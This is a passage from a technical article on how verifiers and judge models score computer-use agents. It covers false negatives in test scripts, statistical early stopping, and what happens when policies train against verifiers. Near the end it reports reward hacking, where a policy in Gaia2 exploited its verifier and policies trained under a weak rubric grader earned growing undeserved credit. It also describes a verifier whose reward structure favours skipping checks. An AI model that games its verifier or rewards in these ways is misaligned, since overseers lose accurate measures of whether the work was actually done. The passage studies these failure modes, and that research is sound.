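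The scripts gave lower figures because they rejected some correct work, even though they checked the real state. In one task, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain it showed. The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" but not the agent's "Mount Huashan.jpg". Annotators found 34 such false negatives among the attempts the scripts failed, and no false positives among those the scripts passed. Incomplete program tests can have the opposite problem and accept incorrect work.

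A verifier can also alter the evidence while inspecting it. In a separate experiment that took a majority vote over repeated checks, Cui and colleagues told the verifier not to write files or change settings, and they used a second model to screen its actions. They recommend running such verifiers in a sandbox with limited permissions.

A verifier that can inspect a program's state can still misjudge what counts as finished. In *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), a verifier checked whether an agent had mirrored an image in the editor GIMP. It found "Undo Flip Layer" in the program's history and gave the full reward of 1, although the save dialog was still open and the agent hadn't saved the image. Its stated reason was that the task hadn't mentioned saving.

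The judge's instructions in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) would lead to the same verdict, because they count a missing save as a failure only if the task asks for one. *OpenComputer* (2026) avoids the question by having its software try to save the file after the agent stops. Its reward is the fraction of checks that pass, so an agent may get partial credit even when the state is checked directly. *CUA-Gym* (2026) had to block reward programs that checked that a file existed but not what it contained, since an empty file would pass.

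### Stopping an attempt early

Some verifiers score an attempt after every step, so that a developer can stop one that is going wrong. As in the robot's bowl task, repeated scoring makes an error more likely, here a false alarm that stops a good attempt. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, describe a test that controls this. After each step t, it calculates

M_t = p(scores so far | failure) / p(scores so far | success)

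If a series of scores is eight times as common in failed attempts as in successful ones, M is 8. The software stops the attempt when M passes a threshold.

If the two probabilities were known exactly, a threshold of 1/α (20 for α = 5%) would ensure that at most a share α of successful attempts ever crossed it, however many steps they took. In practice, the method estimates M from labeled attempts. It then records the highest M reached by each successful attempt in a second set, and puts the threshold above nearly all of these values. The second set must contain at least 59 successful attempts to give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

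This guarantee limits only false negatives, though Sadhuka and colleagues note that a developer can swap the two hypotheses to control the rate at which failures pass the test instead. Neither version can distinguish an unsaved file from a saved one if the verifier gives both the same scores. The guarantee also assumes that new attempts resemble the labeled ones, but training a policy changes its attempts.

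### Training a policy against the verifier

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey from April 2026, calls it an open challenge to keep judges reliable while a policy trains against them. The figures for the Universal Verifier come from recorded attempts, and Fara-1.5 uses the verifier only to select examples for imitation, so neither shows how a policy would behave if it were trained with the verifier's scores as its reward.

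Cui and colleagues trained a policy on VAGEN's verdicts, using 6,000 artificial desktop tasks. The policy's success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3%, 3.8 points higher than with the next best verifier. This result covers only the policy's final success, so it doesn't show whether VAGEN accepted more failures as training went on.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *VeriCUA*. They compared a verifier's verdicts with the true outcomes while a policy trained on those verdicts. VeriCUA consists of a small language model that decides what to check and a second model that runs the checks on the computer. For a task that requires notes on every slide of a presentation, VeriCUA looked for one slide without notes and stopped when it found one. GPT-5.4, in the same role, requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict.

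The deciding model learned from the following rewards:

| Verdict | Without a check | With a check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the model has a probability a of being right from the screenshots alone, its expected reward without a check is 1.7a − 0.7. With a check that raises this probability to b, its expected reward is b − 0.3. Even a check that settles the matter yields 0.7, so checking lowers the expected reward once a exceeds about 82%. Skipping the check saves time, but a convincing near-miss also produces high confidence from the screenshots.

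On recorded OSWorld attempts, VeriCUA's verdicts matched those of the test scripts 82.0% of the time, up from 74.1% when it couldn't make any checks. During the policy's training, it requested a check in only 4.3% of cases, and its verdicts matched the true outcomes 81.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 4.6%, and VeriCUA left 0.4% of cases unresolved. The remaining errors, at least 13.6% of all verdicts, must have been failures that it scored as successes.

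The policy still improved, solving 132 of 280 tasks at least once in four tries, up from 123 before training. With an untrained version of the verifier, it solved 128. The trained verifier agreed with the true outcomes more than the untrained one did throughout training, by 4.2 points in the first half and 3.2 in the second.

These results are encouraging but don't show that VeriCUA would hold up under longer training. Each verifier had only one training run, and a difference of four tasks could be chance. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, measured how much results for computer-use agents vary between runs. At the highest variation they found, a true gain of 7.7 points would appear as a loss in at least a third of single runs. VeriCUA may also have had an advantage that a verifier for new tasks would lack, because it was trained on true outcomes from 280 OSWorld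 tasks, apparently the same ones on which the policy was later trained or tested.

In *Gaia2* (2026), a policy learned to exploit the verifier, and the developers had to add another check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on written answers that a language model scored against a rubric. When the grader was GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, a panel of stronger graders judged about 39% of the newly awarded credit for medical answers to be undeserved at first. That share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.
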